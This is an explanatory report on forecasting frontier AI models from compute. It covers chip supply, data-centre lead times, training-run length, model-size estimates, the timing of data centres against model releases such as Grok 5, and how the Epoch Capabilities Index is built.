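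Estimates of chip numbers based on company accounts are more precise for some companies than for others. For the last quarter of 2024, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia sold 681,000 H100s and H200s, with a 90% range of 580,000 to 797,000. For one of Google's chips, the TPU v6e, it estimated 173,000, with a range of 118,000 to 242,000, which is about twice as wide relative to the estimate.

### Why bigger clusters take longer

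Past growth in orders may not continue, because each increase in scale requires kinds of work that take longer. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated the time from planning a new model to deploying it for different levels of computing spending.

| What the company has to do | Spending on computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About six months |
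| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the lead time. Longer lead times slow growth because investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase at once. They pay for one step, wait to see whether the resulting products make money, and then decide on the next. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing at the time, and that stock was growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year. At a constant rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

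The first three gigawatt sites built since then took 15 to 29 months, which fits the table reasonably well. Spending has not slowed in the way the argument predicts. In November 2026 Epoch AI found that OpenAI's compute spending was tripling each year and Anthropic's was quadrupling. The trend across the whole industry is less clear. The computing power of newly sold chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year after that. Hints of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Rubin.

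Epoch AI gave several reasons why the effect might be weak or late. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, far faster than usual, and developers can apply for permits before they have funding. The added delay might be only four months per tenfold increase. Laboratories could also keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving a larger share of their chips to training. This matters most for forecasting the next model, because training runs can keep growing after growth in the chip supply has begun to slow.

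Electricity supply could also delay the largest training runs. In an earlier study of scaling to 2030, Epoch AI calculated that campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts could support runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. A company that needed more power than the American grid could provide would have to plan new power stations three to five years ahead.

### The longest run worth doing

A company that can't get more chips can train for longer. But chips get cheaper and training methods improve, so a run that starts later can get more from each dollar. Past a certain length, a company would do better to start later and train for less time.

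A simple model gives that length. Suppose a run must finish by a fixed date, and the company has to settle on its chips and methods when it begins. If the two together improve at a continuous rate *g* a year, the value of a run lasting *d* years is proportional to:

d × e^(−gd)

A longer run increases the first factor because it does more computing, but reduces the second because an earlier start means older technology. Their product is largest when *d* = 1/*g*.

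Epoch AI estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result threefold a year, and that chips' performance per dollar improves 1.35 times a year. Together these multiply to 4.05 a year, which makes *g* about 1.4 and the best length for a training run about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This matches Epoch AI's central estimate, which has a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If better methods instead cut the compute needed sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the same calculation would give less than six months.

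Among 38 of the largest language models released since 2020, training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. On that trend, frontier runs would reach the limit on their length around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If training compute grows fivefold a year and longer runs account for a factor of 1.4, growth would slow to about 3.6 times a year once runs stopped getting longer.

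Companies could make up the difference with more chips, which they already rely on heavily. In Epoch AI's breakdown, larger chip counts accounted for about 40% of the growth in training compute among the ten largest models of their time, and 48% among the top five. A developer can also add new chips partway through a run, which weakens the case for waiting. Better utilisation helps less, since Epoch AI found only weak evidence that it has been rising.

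Nesov expects a slowdown for financial reasons. In a 2025 analysis, he calculated that the computing power of a frontier training system was growing 3.55 times a year and its cost 2.35 times. On that trend, a system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He thought companies could just about afford the 2028 system, but could afford the 2030 one only if AI had become far more profitable. If budgets stopped growing, computing power would grow only as fast as computing per dollar improved, about 1.4 times a year. Repeating the growth of 2022 to 2028 would then take about 22 years.

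### Reading model sizes from chip generations

Nesov also estimates the size of future models from the chips that companies will use to train them and the chips that will run them for customers.

For a 2026 model, he assumes that a company pretrains on 300 megawatts of chips, or about 200,000 H100s, for three months. With 8-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, that gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. He then assumes a "mixture of experts", a design in which the model uses only some of its parameters for each token, here one in eight. From published experiments he infers that such a model makes the best use of its compute with about 120 training tokens per active parameter. If *N* is the number of active parameters, the counting formula becomes:

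1.3 × 10^27 = 6 × N × 120N

This gives about 1.3 trillion active parameters, or 10 trillion in total.

A model of that size is useful as a main product only if the company can run it quickly and cheaply, which depends on memory. To produce each piece of text, chips read the model's parameters from fast memory. A group of closely linked chips can share this work almost as if it were one chip. Eight H100s in a server have 640 gigabytes of this memory in total, whereas a rack of 72 Blackwell chips has about 14,000. If a model is too big for one group, its work must pass through several in turn, and each group adds a delay.

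Nesov estimates a limit on model size from generation speed and memory. He sets a target of 80 tokens a second for each user and assumes a technique that makes generation three times faster, so each pass through the model can take up to 37.5 milliseconds. Half of the memory holds parameters, at four bits each. Two of the Blackwell racks can complete a pass in 36 milliseconds, but three would need 48, so the limit is the number of parameters two racks can hold, about 27 trillion.

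| Year of model | Power for pretraining | Training compute (FLOP) | Total parameters suited to that compute | Most parameters that can run at the target speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 50 MW | 2 × 10^26 | 4.2 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| 2025 | 150 MW | 6 × 10^26 | 7.2 trillion | 27 trillion |
| 2026 | 300 MW | 1.3 × 10^27 | 10 trillion | 20–27 trillion |
| 2027 | 1 GW | 6 × 10^27 | 30 trillion | 83 trillion |
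| 2028 | 3 GW | 2 × 10^28 | 240 trillion | 442 trillion |

By these estimates, companies in 2024 could train a much larger model than they could run well. They had to make the model smaller or accept that it would be slow and expensive to run. A forecaster who knew only the size of the training cluster would have expected a model that was too big, or expected it too soon.

In late 2025 Nesov used this argument to predict differences between companies. OpenAI depended on Nvidia, and he expected that it would not have enough Blackwell racks to make a larger model its main product until mid to late 2026. It might release one sooner, but with high prices or tight usage limits. Google and Anthropic could use Google's Ironwood TPUs, whose smallest groups have about 50,000 gigabytes of memory.

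The method is sensitive to technical details. Nesov earlier expected companies without TPUs to lag until 2028 or 2029 in running models with tens of trillions of parameters. His 2026 estimates are less restrictive, partly because Rubin's faster memory lets a model run across four racks at the target speed. There is also evidence that small groups of chips can do more than the argument assumes. The Chinese company DeepSeek ran its V3 model across 320 chips in 40 servers, though Nesov doubts this would work for the largest models.

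The training estimates are uncertain too. Nesov pieced together the power figures from contracts, interviews and past growth, and they describe the training run a company could carry out, though it may choose a much smaller one. From 2027 the estimates also depend on his guess that developers have about 200 trillion tokens of unique training data. The 2027 model would ideally use 350 trillion, so he assumes that its developer would repeat some data and make the model larger to compensate.

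### How losing chips could delay a model

Export controls illustrate how reduced access to chips could delay model releases. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, usually has a major release every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported on 26 November, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. A week earlier, the United States had begun to require licences for Chinese companies' use of large amounts of advanced American computing power abroad.

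Moonshot was short of chips even before the rule. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that the company had stopped taking new subscribers for its Kimi K3 model because it lacked the computing power to meet demand. Nine days later, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reported that Moonshot was seeking more Blackwell chips for a significantly larger successor. Moonshot therefore needs more chips to serve its customers and train its next model at the same time.

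Chinese hardware offers only a limited substitute. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. That equals roughly 100,000 H100s, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in three months if one developer had the whole site.

If Moonshot lost half its training chips and kept the run the same size, the formula would give twice the training time. But neither the number of chips it would lose nor the size of its next run is public, so outsiders can't check the company's reported estimate this way.

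Chips are also only one reason for delays in China. Moonshot's rival Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November. One source told The Business Times that it was delayed because better safeguards at American laboratories had made it harder to train on their models' answers (a technique called distillation). The chip rule could now push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.AI still released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, built on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5, so a delay to a much larger model need not stop new releases.

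## Which new data centres were followed by new models

Multiplying a site's chips by months of use gives the largest training run it could complete. But only past cases can show how long a company takes to turn a new site into a released model, and there are few of them.

The lag is the time between new capacity coming on and a model's release. The release date is easy to find, but the capacity date is less clear because large sites open in stages. The table below counts from the first large block of chips at each site in Epoch AI's June 2026 data, except that it counts from a site expansion for Grok 4 and from Microsoft's announcement of the finished machine for GPT-4.5. "Inferred" means the link between site and model rests on timing and circumstantial evidence, such as who uses the site.

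| Site | Capacity came on (H100-equivalents) | Model | Release | Lag | Link between site and model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | September 2024 (100,000) | Grok 3 | February 2025 | 5.5 months | Documented in advance |
| Colossus 1, expanded | By February 2025 (200,000) | Grok 4 | July 2025 | At least 4.7 months | Documented afterwards |
| Microsoft's machine for GPT-4's successor, possibly at Goodyear | Announced May 2024 | GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 9 months | Machine documented, location inferred |
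| New Carlisle (Project Rainier) | June 2025 (300,000) | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 months | Inferred |
| Abilene | September 2025 (130,000) | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 2.5 months | Inferred |
| Colossus 2 | October 2025 (280,000) | Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 8.5 months | Inferred |
| Colossus 2 | October 2025 (280,000) | Grok 5 | Unreleased in early December 2026 | More than 13 months | Documented in advance |

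Released models with a documented link to a new data centre followed it by about five to nine months. Grok 5 has already taken longer and has no release date. Leaving it out would make the lags look too short, because the slowest projects are the most likely to be unfinished. The evidence therefore supports about five months as a fast case but doesn't establish an upper limit.

### How firm the links are

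Colossus 1 and Grok 3 are the best-documented pair. In September 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that xAI would use the new Memphis cluster to train Grok 3, which Musk hoped to release by December. Grok 3 came out on 17 February 2025. The lag is plausible, since a three-month training run would have left ten weeks for the remaining work. xAI had no other large site in Epoch AI's data at the time, so it almost certainly trained Grok 3 in Memphis.

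xAI then trained a second model at the same site. xAI (2026) credits Colossus with the Grok 4 series and says that the company used "pretraining-scale compute" for reinforcement learning. *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, puts the base models of Grok 3 and Grok 4 at the same size, about three trillion parameters. So the extra chips seem to have gone largely into post-training. Epoch AI's date for the expansion to 200,000 H100-equivalents is the day xAI launched Grok 3, which may be when the company announced the chips rather than when they started running.

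GPT-4.5 appears to have been trained on a new Microsoft supercomputer, but the machine's location is less clear. *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026) recounts that Microsoft announced a huge new supercomputer in May 2024, designed to train the successor to GPT-4. Glenn Lockwood, who worked on Microsoft's training clusters at the time, doesn't name the model or the site, but his dates and description match GPT-4.5.

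Outside analysts have suggested that GPT-4.5 was trained at Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona, which they assumed had 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the site had the equivalent of only 58,000 H100s in mid-January 2025, six weeks before the model's release, and 210,000 by September. Three months of training on 58,000 H100s would give about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, or twice that in 8-bit, while 100,000 would give 3 to 6 × 10^26. If the model was trained on 100,000 H100s, either Goodyear had more chips than Epoch AI counted or some of the training happened elsewhere. At launch, OpenAI described pretraining across more than one data centre, which suggests the second explanation.

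Amazon said it built Project Rainier, whose main site is New Carlisle, to train "future versions" of Anthropic's models. That statement doesn't identify a particular model. After the first capacity came on in June 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August, Sonnet 4.5 in September, Haiku 4.5 in October and Opus 4.5 in November. Any day in those five months was followed by a new Claude model within eight weeks, whether or not a data centre had opened. The table uses Opus 4.5 because it was the most capable of the four, but a forecaster who preferred a shorter lag could get one of six weeks by choosing Opus 4.1.

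Anthropic may also not have needed a site of this size for a single run. Kaplan estimates that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, which the first 300,000 H100-equivalents at New Carlisle could have supplied in about ten days.

The Abilene pairing is weaker still. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, before the first building there started operating. GPT-5.1 followed in November and GPT-5.2 in December. The two and a half months between the building's start and GPT-5.2 left very little time for a large pretraining run, post-training and safety tests, so Abilene probably contributed at most to that model's later stages. This interval is a poor guide to how quickly a company can train a new model from scratch.

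Colossus 2 shows how much the result depends on the choice of starting date. Band Protocol's *Elon Musk SpaceXAI Colossus 2* reproduces Musk's April 2026 list of seven models then in training there, including two with 1.5 trillion parameters. In June, Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) reported that a model of that size had finished training and was due for release in mid-June. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July. This was probably the same model, released about three weeks late.

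Grok 4.5 came out eight and a half months after the site's first 280,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, three months after April 2026, by which time the site had doubled in size, and a week after 1 July, when Epoch AI expected the site to pass a million. Using xAI's own figures would change the construction dates, because the company reported more than a million H100-equivalents across its two Memphis sites at the end of 2025, about double Epoch AI's count.

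### GPT-5 and Behemoth

Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which was trained on the largest machine of its day. OpenAI has not published either figure. A forecast extrapolating from GPT-4.5 would have predicted a larger training run for GPT-5. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI could improve a model with less compute through post-training than by making it bigger, and did not have time to do both at full scale. Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be temporary because the easiest gains from post-training would run out.

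The cost of serving GPT-4.5 was also a reason not to build another model of that size. At launch, OpenAI charged 15 times as much per token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, its main model. If OpenAI's profit margins on the two were similar and GPT-4o ran on one server with eight H100s, as Lockwood assumes, each copy of GPT-4.5 needed about 120 H100s. OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it would withdraw the model from developers, and did so in July, five months after release. This fits Nesov's estimate that companies in 2024 could train much larger models than they could run well.

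OpenAI had the new computing capacity and was willing to train, and it did release a more capable flagship model, GPT-5. But a forecast of GPT-5's size based on the largest available computing cluster would have been wrong.

Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth is a different kind of failure, because Meta announced the model and then held it back. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in May that Meta had first planned to release it in April, then in June, and now expected "fall or later". Meta's engineers were struggling to improve the model substantially. Meta had never publicly committed to a date, and it had released smaller Llama 4 models in April.

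Behemoth's training run was also about a tenth the size of Grok 4's. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives it two trillion parameters, of which 288 billion were active for each token, and more than 30 trillion tokens of training data, which comes to about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A shortage of chips is therefore unlikely to have caused the delay. The reported problem was the quality of the model, which would not have been visible in satellite images of Meta's sites.

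### What became of Grok 5's dates

Musk presented Grok 5 in November 2025 as a model with six trillion parameters, twice the size of its predecessors. According to R&D World, xAI originally planned to launch it by the end of that year. The target then moved to the first quarter of 2026. On 6 January xAI said that Grok 5 was "currently in training", and the quarter ended without a release.

On 4 August Musk told investors that Grok 5 "should be out before the end of this year", according to the transcript published by SpaceX (2026), which by then owned xAI. On 10 November a user asked whether Grok 4.8 could beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Musk answered that it could not, but he thought Grok 5 should, perhaps in another two or three months, which would mean January or February 2027. In early December, 凤凰网 reported that Grok 5 was still unreleased and that several versions of Grok 4.8 were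 in beta testing.

For a year, the promised release was never more than about five months away. A forecaster who accepted each new date would have been wrong each time a deadline passed and would have learned little from the revisions.

Construction doesn't explain the delay well. By the rule of thumb, training on the first 280,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 from mid-October 2025 to mid-March 2026 would have taken about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly three times the compute of Grok 4. xAI could therefore have finished a record-sized run there within the first quarter of 2026.

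Changes to the project are a more plausible cause. Musk's April list included models with six and ten trillion parameters, and he didn't say which would become Grok 5. In August he said the company would add all the data SpaceX had produced over 25 years. In December he said engineers had spent six to eight months rewriting the software for training, reinforcement learning and running models. Any of these could have forced xAI to restart or extend the training.

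The length of the training also supports this. In May, SpaceX's stock-market filing still described Grok 5 as "currently being trained" at Colossus 2 (quoted in Willison, 2026). A single run from January to December would have lasted eleven months, compared with Epoch AI's central estimate of 8.6 months for the longest run worth doing. The company more likely restarted training, or finished pretraining and had trouble with later stages.

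### When a site changes tenants

In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to supply Anthropic with computing from both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Musk's explanation that his company had already moved its training to the newer site. Anthropic is to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice. 凤凰网 reports that the agreements involve about 325,000 Nvidia chips.

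Because of the deal, using a database to match sites with models can give the wrong result. Epoch AI's table lists the current user in every row, so it gives Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 even for September 2024, when xAI was about to train Grok 3 there. Anyone who read that column as the user at the time would match Colossus 1 with a Claude model and miss its link to Grok 3, which is the best-documented pairing in the record.

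It also makes forecasts for Colossus 2 less certain. SpaceX told investors in August that new computing capacity was paying for itself in less than a year, and that it had just signed another $6.7 billion of cloud contracts covering six months from October. At those prices, SpaceX gives up a lot of rent on each chip that Musk's engineers use for Grok 5. More of the capacity added at the site in the second half of 2026 may therefore have gone to cloud customers than to Grok.

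The lease also doesn't show that Anthropic is about to train a larger model. IDC (2026), a market research firm, argued in May that serving customers had become a larger operational burden for Anthropic than training, because software agents make many calls to a model for each task. It expected Anthropic to use the Colossus capacity to meet that demand. The 90-day notice period is also shorter than the lag for any documented pair in the table, so a site can change hands before the model expected from it appears.

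### Does a better model need a giant site?

Lockwood's May 2026 case against giant supercomputers starts with GPT-4.5. He says OpenAI used the full capability of Microsoft's machine to produce a model that was not very good for its cost. Around the same time, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which was cheaper to run and much better received.

He infers that OpenAI trained the reasoning model on a smaller and older machine. The two models came out only a few months apart, so they probably did not share a machine, and Microsoft had not mentioned a second supercomputer of that size. OpenAI also described at length how hard GPT-4.5 was to train, but never mentioned similar trouble with the reasoning model. The inference is reasonable, but none of this evidence shows how much computing the reasoning model took.

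Lockwood describes the engineering difficulties of very large runs. The chips, and the processors and networking around them, are often the first of their kind. Engineers encounter faults that nobody has seen before, and specialists have to watch the system day and night. A run can also go wrong after weeks of apparently normal progress, leaving a useless model. From data on a couple of dozen recent production runs, he concludes that developers now prefer to train medium-sized models for hours or days.

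Lockwood argues that companies keep building giant sites mostly because of sunk costs. Microsoft bought the land for Fairwater Wisconsin in 2023, soon after GPT-4 had made sheer scale look like the way to improve models, and the site took until 2026 to build.

The main comparison in this argument is between models that differ in both size and training method. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 without the reasoning training that made the other model successful, so its disappointing reception doesn't show how well a model of that size would do with the same training. Lockwood also doesn't say which companies produced his couple of dozen runs. If few of them came from frontier laboratories, they are weak evidence of how those laboratories train their flagship models.

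The companies evidently still expected to need very large campuses, since sunk cost cannot explain the sites they started later. Epoch AI's first entries for OpenAI's Stargate sites in New Mexico and Michigan date from October and December 2025, months after OpenAI shut down GPT-4.5. Its data also include a projection of 3.7 million H100-equivalents at Meta's Hyperion site by the start of 2028.

AI companies could need new data centres for work other than one enormous pretraining run. Lockwood points out that a job lasting a month on 10,000 chips takes about three days on 100,000, so researchers find out much sooner whether an idea works and can try more ideas. Reinforcement learning can also use a lot of capacity, as xAI's account of Grok 4 shows, and so can serving customers.

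This is a good reason to expect large sites to remain useful, but it gives less support to forecasts based on the size of the largest site. Experiments, attempts at reinforcement-learning tasks and customers' requests are easier to divide among sites than pretraining. If they take up most of the new capacity, a company's total computing capacity matters more than the size of its largest site. A new site would then speed up research in general, without leading to any particular model.

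### Training across several sites

Even pretraining may not have to happen at a single site. Epoch AI analysed a hypothetical training run on 10 gigawatts of chips, spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States and connected by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. At 30% utilisation, the chips would perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days, a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4.

The method is called data parallelism. Each site holds a full copy of the model and processes a different share of the same batch of training data. The site then calculates how the model's parameters should change and exchanges the result with the other sites. Every site applies the combined change to its own copy before starting the next batch, so all the copies stay identical.

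Distance matters because the sites may have to wait for each other after every batch. In Epoch AI's example, a model with 72 trillion parameters trains on 2,000 trillion tokens, in batches of 1.1 billion. That makes about 1.8 million updates, so each has to take less than five seconds for the run to finish in 100 days. To keep the slowdown below 5%, the sites have to exchange their results within a quarter of a second.

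Signals would take about 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. Sending the data would take most of the time, and with a fast enough connection the whole exchange would take about 220 milliseconds. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, even excluding the chips.

Companies are still well short of this in practice. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several buildings, but they were close together. Nvidia tested split training over 1,000 kilometres, but with a model of 340 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest models. Microsoft says it is designing its Fairwater sites for training across distant regions.

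Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large campuses as long as they can get enough power. Long-distance links between sites add points of failure, and a company would need permits and skilled workers in many places. Some future training methods might also require more communication than a long-distance network can handle. Epoch AI expects single sites of up to about a gigawatt, and networks of sites once training runs need more than 10 gigawatts. Between those levels, the choice depends on how much power local utilities can supply.

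This could affect forecasts sooner, because a company can combine two or three campuses long before it needs 23. In Epoch AI's June 2026 data, the three Amazon sites that Anthropic uses in Indiana and Mississippi together had about 1.07 million H100-equivalents, of which the largest site, New Carlisle, had 690,000. If Anthropic could train across all three, a forecaster who looked only at New Carlisle would underestimate its largest possible run by about a third. The date on which one campus passes a given size would also be much less useful for forecasting.

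### Cause, coincidence or selective memory

The case that a new data centre led to a new model is strongest for Grok 3. xAI built Colossus 1 to train Grok 3, reporters said so before the model existed, and the company had nowhere else to train it. Without the site, a model of that size would almost certainly have come later. The case is nearly as strong that Microsoft's machine made the GPT-4.5 training run possible, though GPT-4.5 did not become a lasting flagship.

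Timing alone is almost no evidence that the other completed data centres contributed to the models paired with them. When a company releases a model every month or two, some model will follow every new data centre, and the analyst can choose which one to count. New Carlisle may well have contributed to several Claude models, but the dates would look much the same if it had only run models for customers.

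The pattern looks even stronger because people remember the sites that match a famous model. Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta became the largest site in Epoch AI's data in October 2025, but no well-known model is linked to it. Google last had the largest site in August 2024, and in the June data it was not due to have it again until October 2027. Google still released Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 in the meantime and remained one of the leading developers, so a developer evidently does not need the largest site to build a frontier model.

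A fairer test uses only the four links between sites and models that companies stated in advance. The machines for Grok 3 and for GPT-4's successor each produced a model within nine months. Amazon's promise of "future versions" of Claude was too vague to test. Grok 5, which was linked to Colossus 2, has missed every target date that has passed. If Musk's latest estimate is right, it will arrive 15 or 16 months after the site's first chips, nearly three times as long as Grok 3 took.

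## How the Epoch Capabilities Index is calculated

Forecasters who start from benchmark scores need a measure that works across several years of progress, and no single benchmark does. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate (the best models all score near the top) within one to three years. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, which left later models little room to improve. It scored only 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of much harder competition problems, but by August 2025 GPT-5 scored 87%, and forecasters again needed a harder benchmark.

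Each benchmark covers only one stretch of progress. Even a very hard one can't cover the whole range, because weaker models all score close to zero on it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to join these stretches together. Its authors came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which also funded the work. Epoch AI publishes the resulting index independently. The index included 41 benchmarks in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

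### Capability, difficulty and slope

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners use "item response theory" to compare students who sat different exams. Here the students are AI models and the exams are benchmarks. The formula for the expected score of a given model on a given benchmark is:

Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, published as its ECI. *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope. The formula is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%. When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%.

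The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, while ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. A steeper benchmark therefore separates models of similar capability better, but it saturates sooner.

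### Comparing models that took different tests

Rearranging the formula gives the gap between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty:

C − D = ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ α

Suppose model X was tested only on an easy benchmark and model Y only on a hard one, and both scored 73%. These scores alone can't show how far apart the two models are, but a third model, Z, was tested on both benchmarks, so its scores can be used to compare X and Y.

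| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 73% | No score |
| Model Y | No score | 73% |
| Model Z | 88% | 27% |

This example assumes that both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1 and sets the difficulty of the easy one at 100. A score of 73% puts a model about 10 points above a benchmark's difficulty, so X has a capability of 110. A score of 88% puts Z 20 points above the easy benchmark, at 120. Z's 27% on the hard benchmark puts it 10 points below that benchmark's difficulty, which must therefore be 130. Y is 10 points above the hard benchmark, at 140. Y therefore leads X by 30 points, although they never took the same test.

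The difficulty and capability estimates depend on the slopes. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 0.2, its difficulty would be 125 and Y's capability would be 130, which would cut Y's lead to 20 points.

In practice nobody knows the slopes in advance, so the calculation has to estimate them too, which requires many more overlapping results. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible pairings. They estimated one number for each model and two for each benchmark by finding the values that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones, with a small penalty on extreme values. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted formula explained 81% of the variation in scores on average.

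The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so newer models get higher scores only if they do better on the tests.

### Why GPT-5 scores 150

The formula uses capability and difficulty only to calculate the gap between them, so adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty would not change the predicted scores. Doubling them all and halving the slopes would not change the scores either. Someone therefore has to choose where the scale starts and how large a point is.

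Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of zero and a slope of one. On that scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and converts every other model's score to match:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) ÷ (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

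OpenAI's o3 model, for example, scored 2.51 on the original scale. That converts to 130 + 20 × 0.70 ÷ 0.84, or about 147. One unit on the original scale equals about 24 ECI points.

The starting point is arbitrary, so ratios between scores are meaningless. On the same test results, GPT-5 scores 46% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the original scale but 15% higher on the ECI.

### How certain a score is

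Epoch AI now calculates the index with Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. A model's published ECI is the average of its plausible values, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. Epoch AI previously estimated the uncertainty by recalculating the index on many random samples of the test results.

The Bayesian version also allows for noise in the test results, with more noise on some benchmarks than others. For each benchmark, the assumed noise is largest at an expected score of 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. But the curve flattens towards its ends, so a small difference in score there can correspond to a large difference in capability. By Epoch AI's formulas, a score of 95% leaves a model's capability about 2.3 times as uncertain as a score of 50% on the same test.

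For this reason, a model needs at least four normalised scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index. The older rule required four benchmark results, whatever the scores. The stricter rule could delay a frontier model's ECI. If the model scores above 90% on most tests, forecasters have to wait until someone has run it on enough harder ones.

The two anchor models have no interval because their scores are fixed. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. The intervals can be lopsided. For example, Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval of 151.5 to 158.4. The interval extends further above the score than below it, probably because the model was near the top of many benchmarks, where high scores can rule out a low capability more easily than a very high one.

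The margin between a new record and the previous one can be smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. In Epoch AI's list of record models, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 in March 2025 and o3 scored 147.1 in April. Their intervals were 142.6 to 147.3 and 145.3 to 148.5, so o3's actual lead may have been much smaller than 2.5 points, or larger.

### One score for each model

Many models have settings that control how long they reason before answering, and Epoch AI scored these settings separately in its early data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an ECI of 138.1 in its ordinary setting and 142.5 with a large allowance for reasoning. More reasoning didn't always raise the score. GPT-5 scored 150.0 at its medium setting and 149.6 at its high one.

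Aigazine reports that the index now uses each model's strongest result across all settings. This gives each model a single score, which makes records easier to identify. But a model's best results on different benchmarks may come from different settings, so its ECI may not describe any one setting that a customer could choose. A model tested in more settings also has more chances to get a lucky high score.

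### What a score means on a real test

An ECI can be converted back into expected scores on particular benchmarks. The table shows real results from Epoch AI's early data on three maths benchmarks. The hardest, FrontierMath, consists of problems written by professional mathematicians. A dash means the data had no score for that model on that benchmark.

| Model and setting | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
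|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-13B | 105 | 34% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 92% | 1% | – |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 129 | – | 6% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (long reasoning) | 139 | – | 58% | 3% |
| o3 (high) | 144 | – | 84% | 10% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 150 | – | 87% | 25% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores about 10 ECI points higher than GPT-4o, with gains of 52 percentage points on OTIS Mock AIME but only three on FrontierMath. GPT-5 scores about 6 ECI points higher than o3, but it gained more on FrontierMath (15 percentage points) than on OTIS Mock AIME (three).

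The conversion works much better for the average model than for any particular one. Four models in the same data had ECIs between 136.2 and 136.8 but scored 22%, 38%, 47% and 51% on OTIS Mock AIME. A forecaster who correctly predicted the next model's ECI could still be far wrong about its score on a single test.

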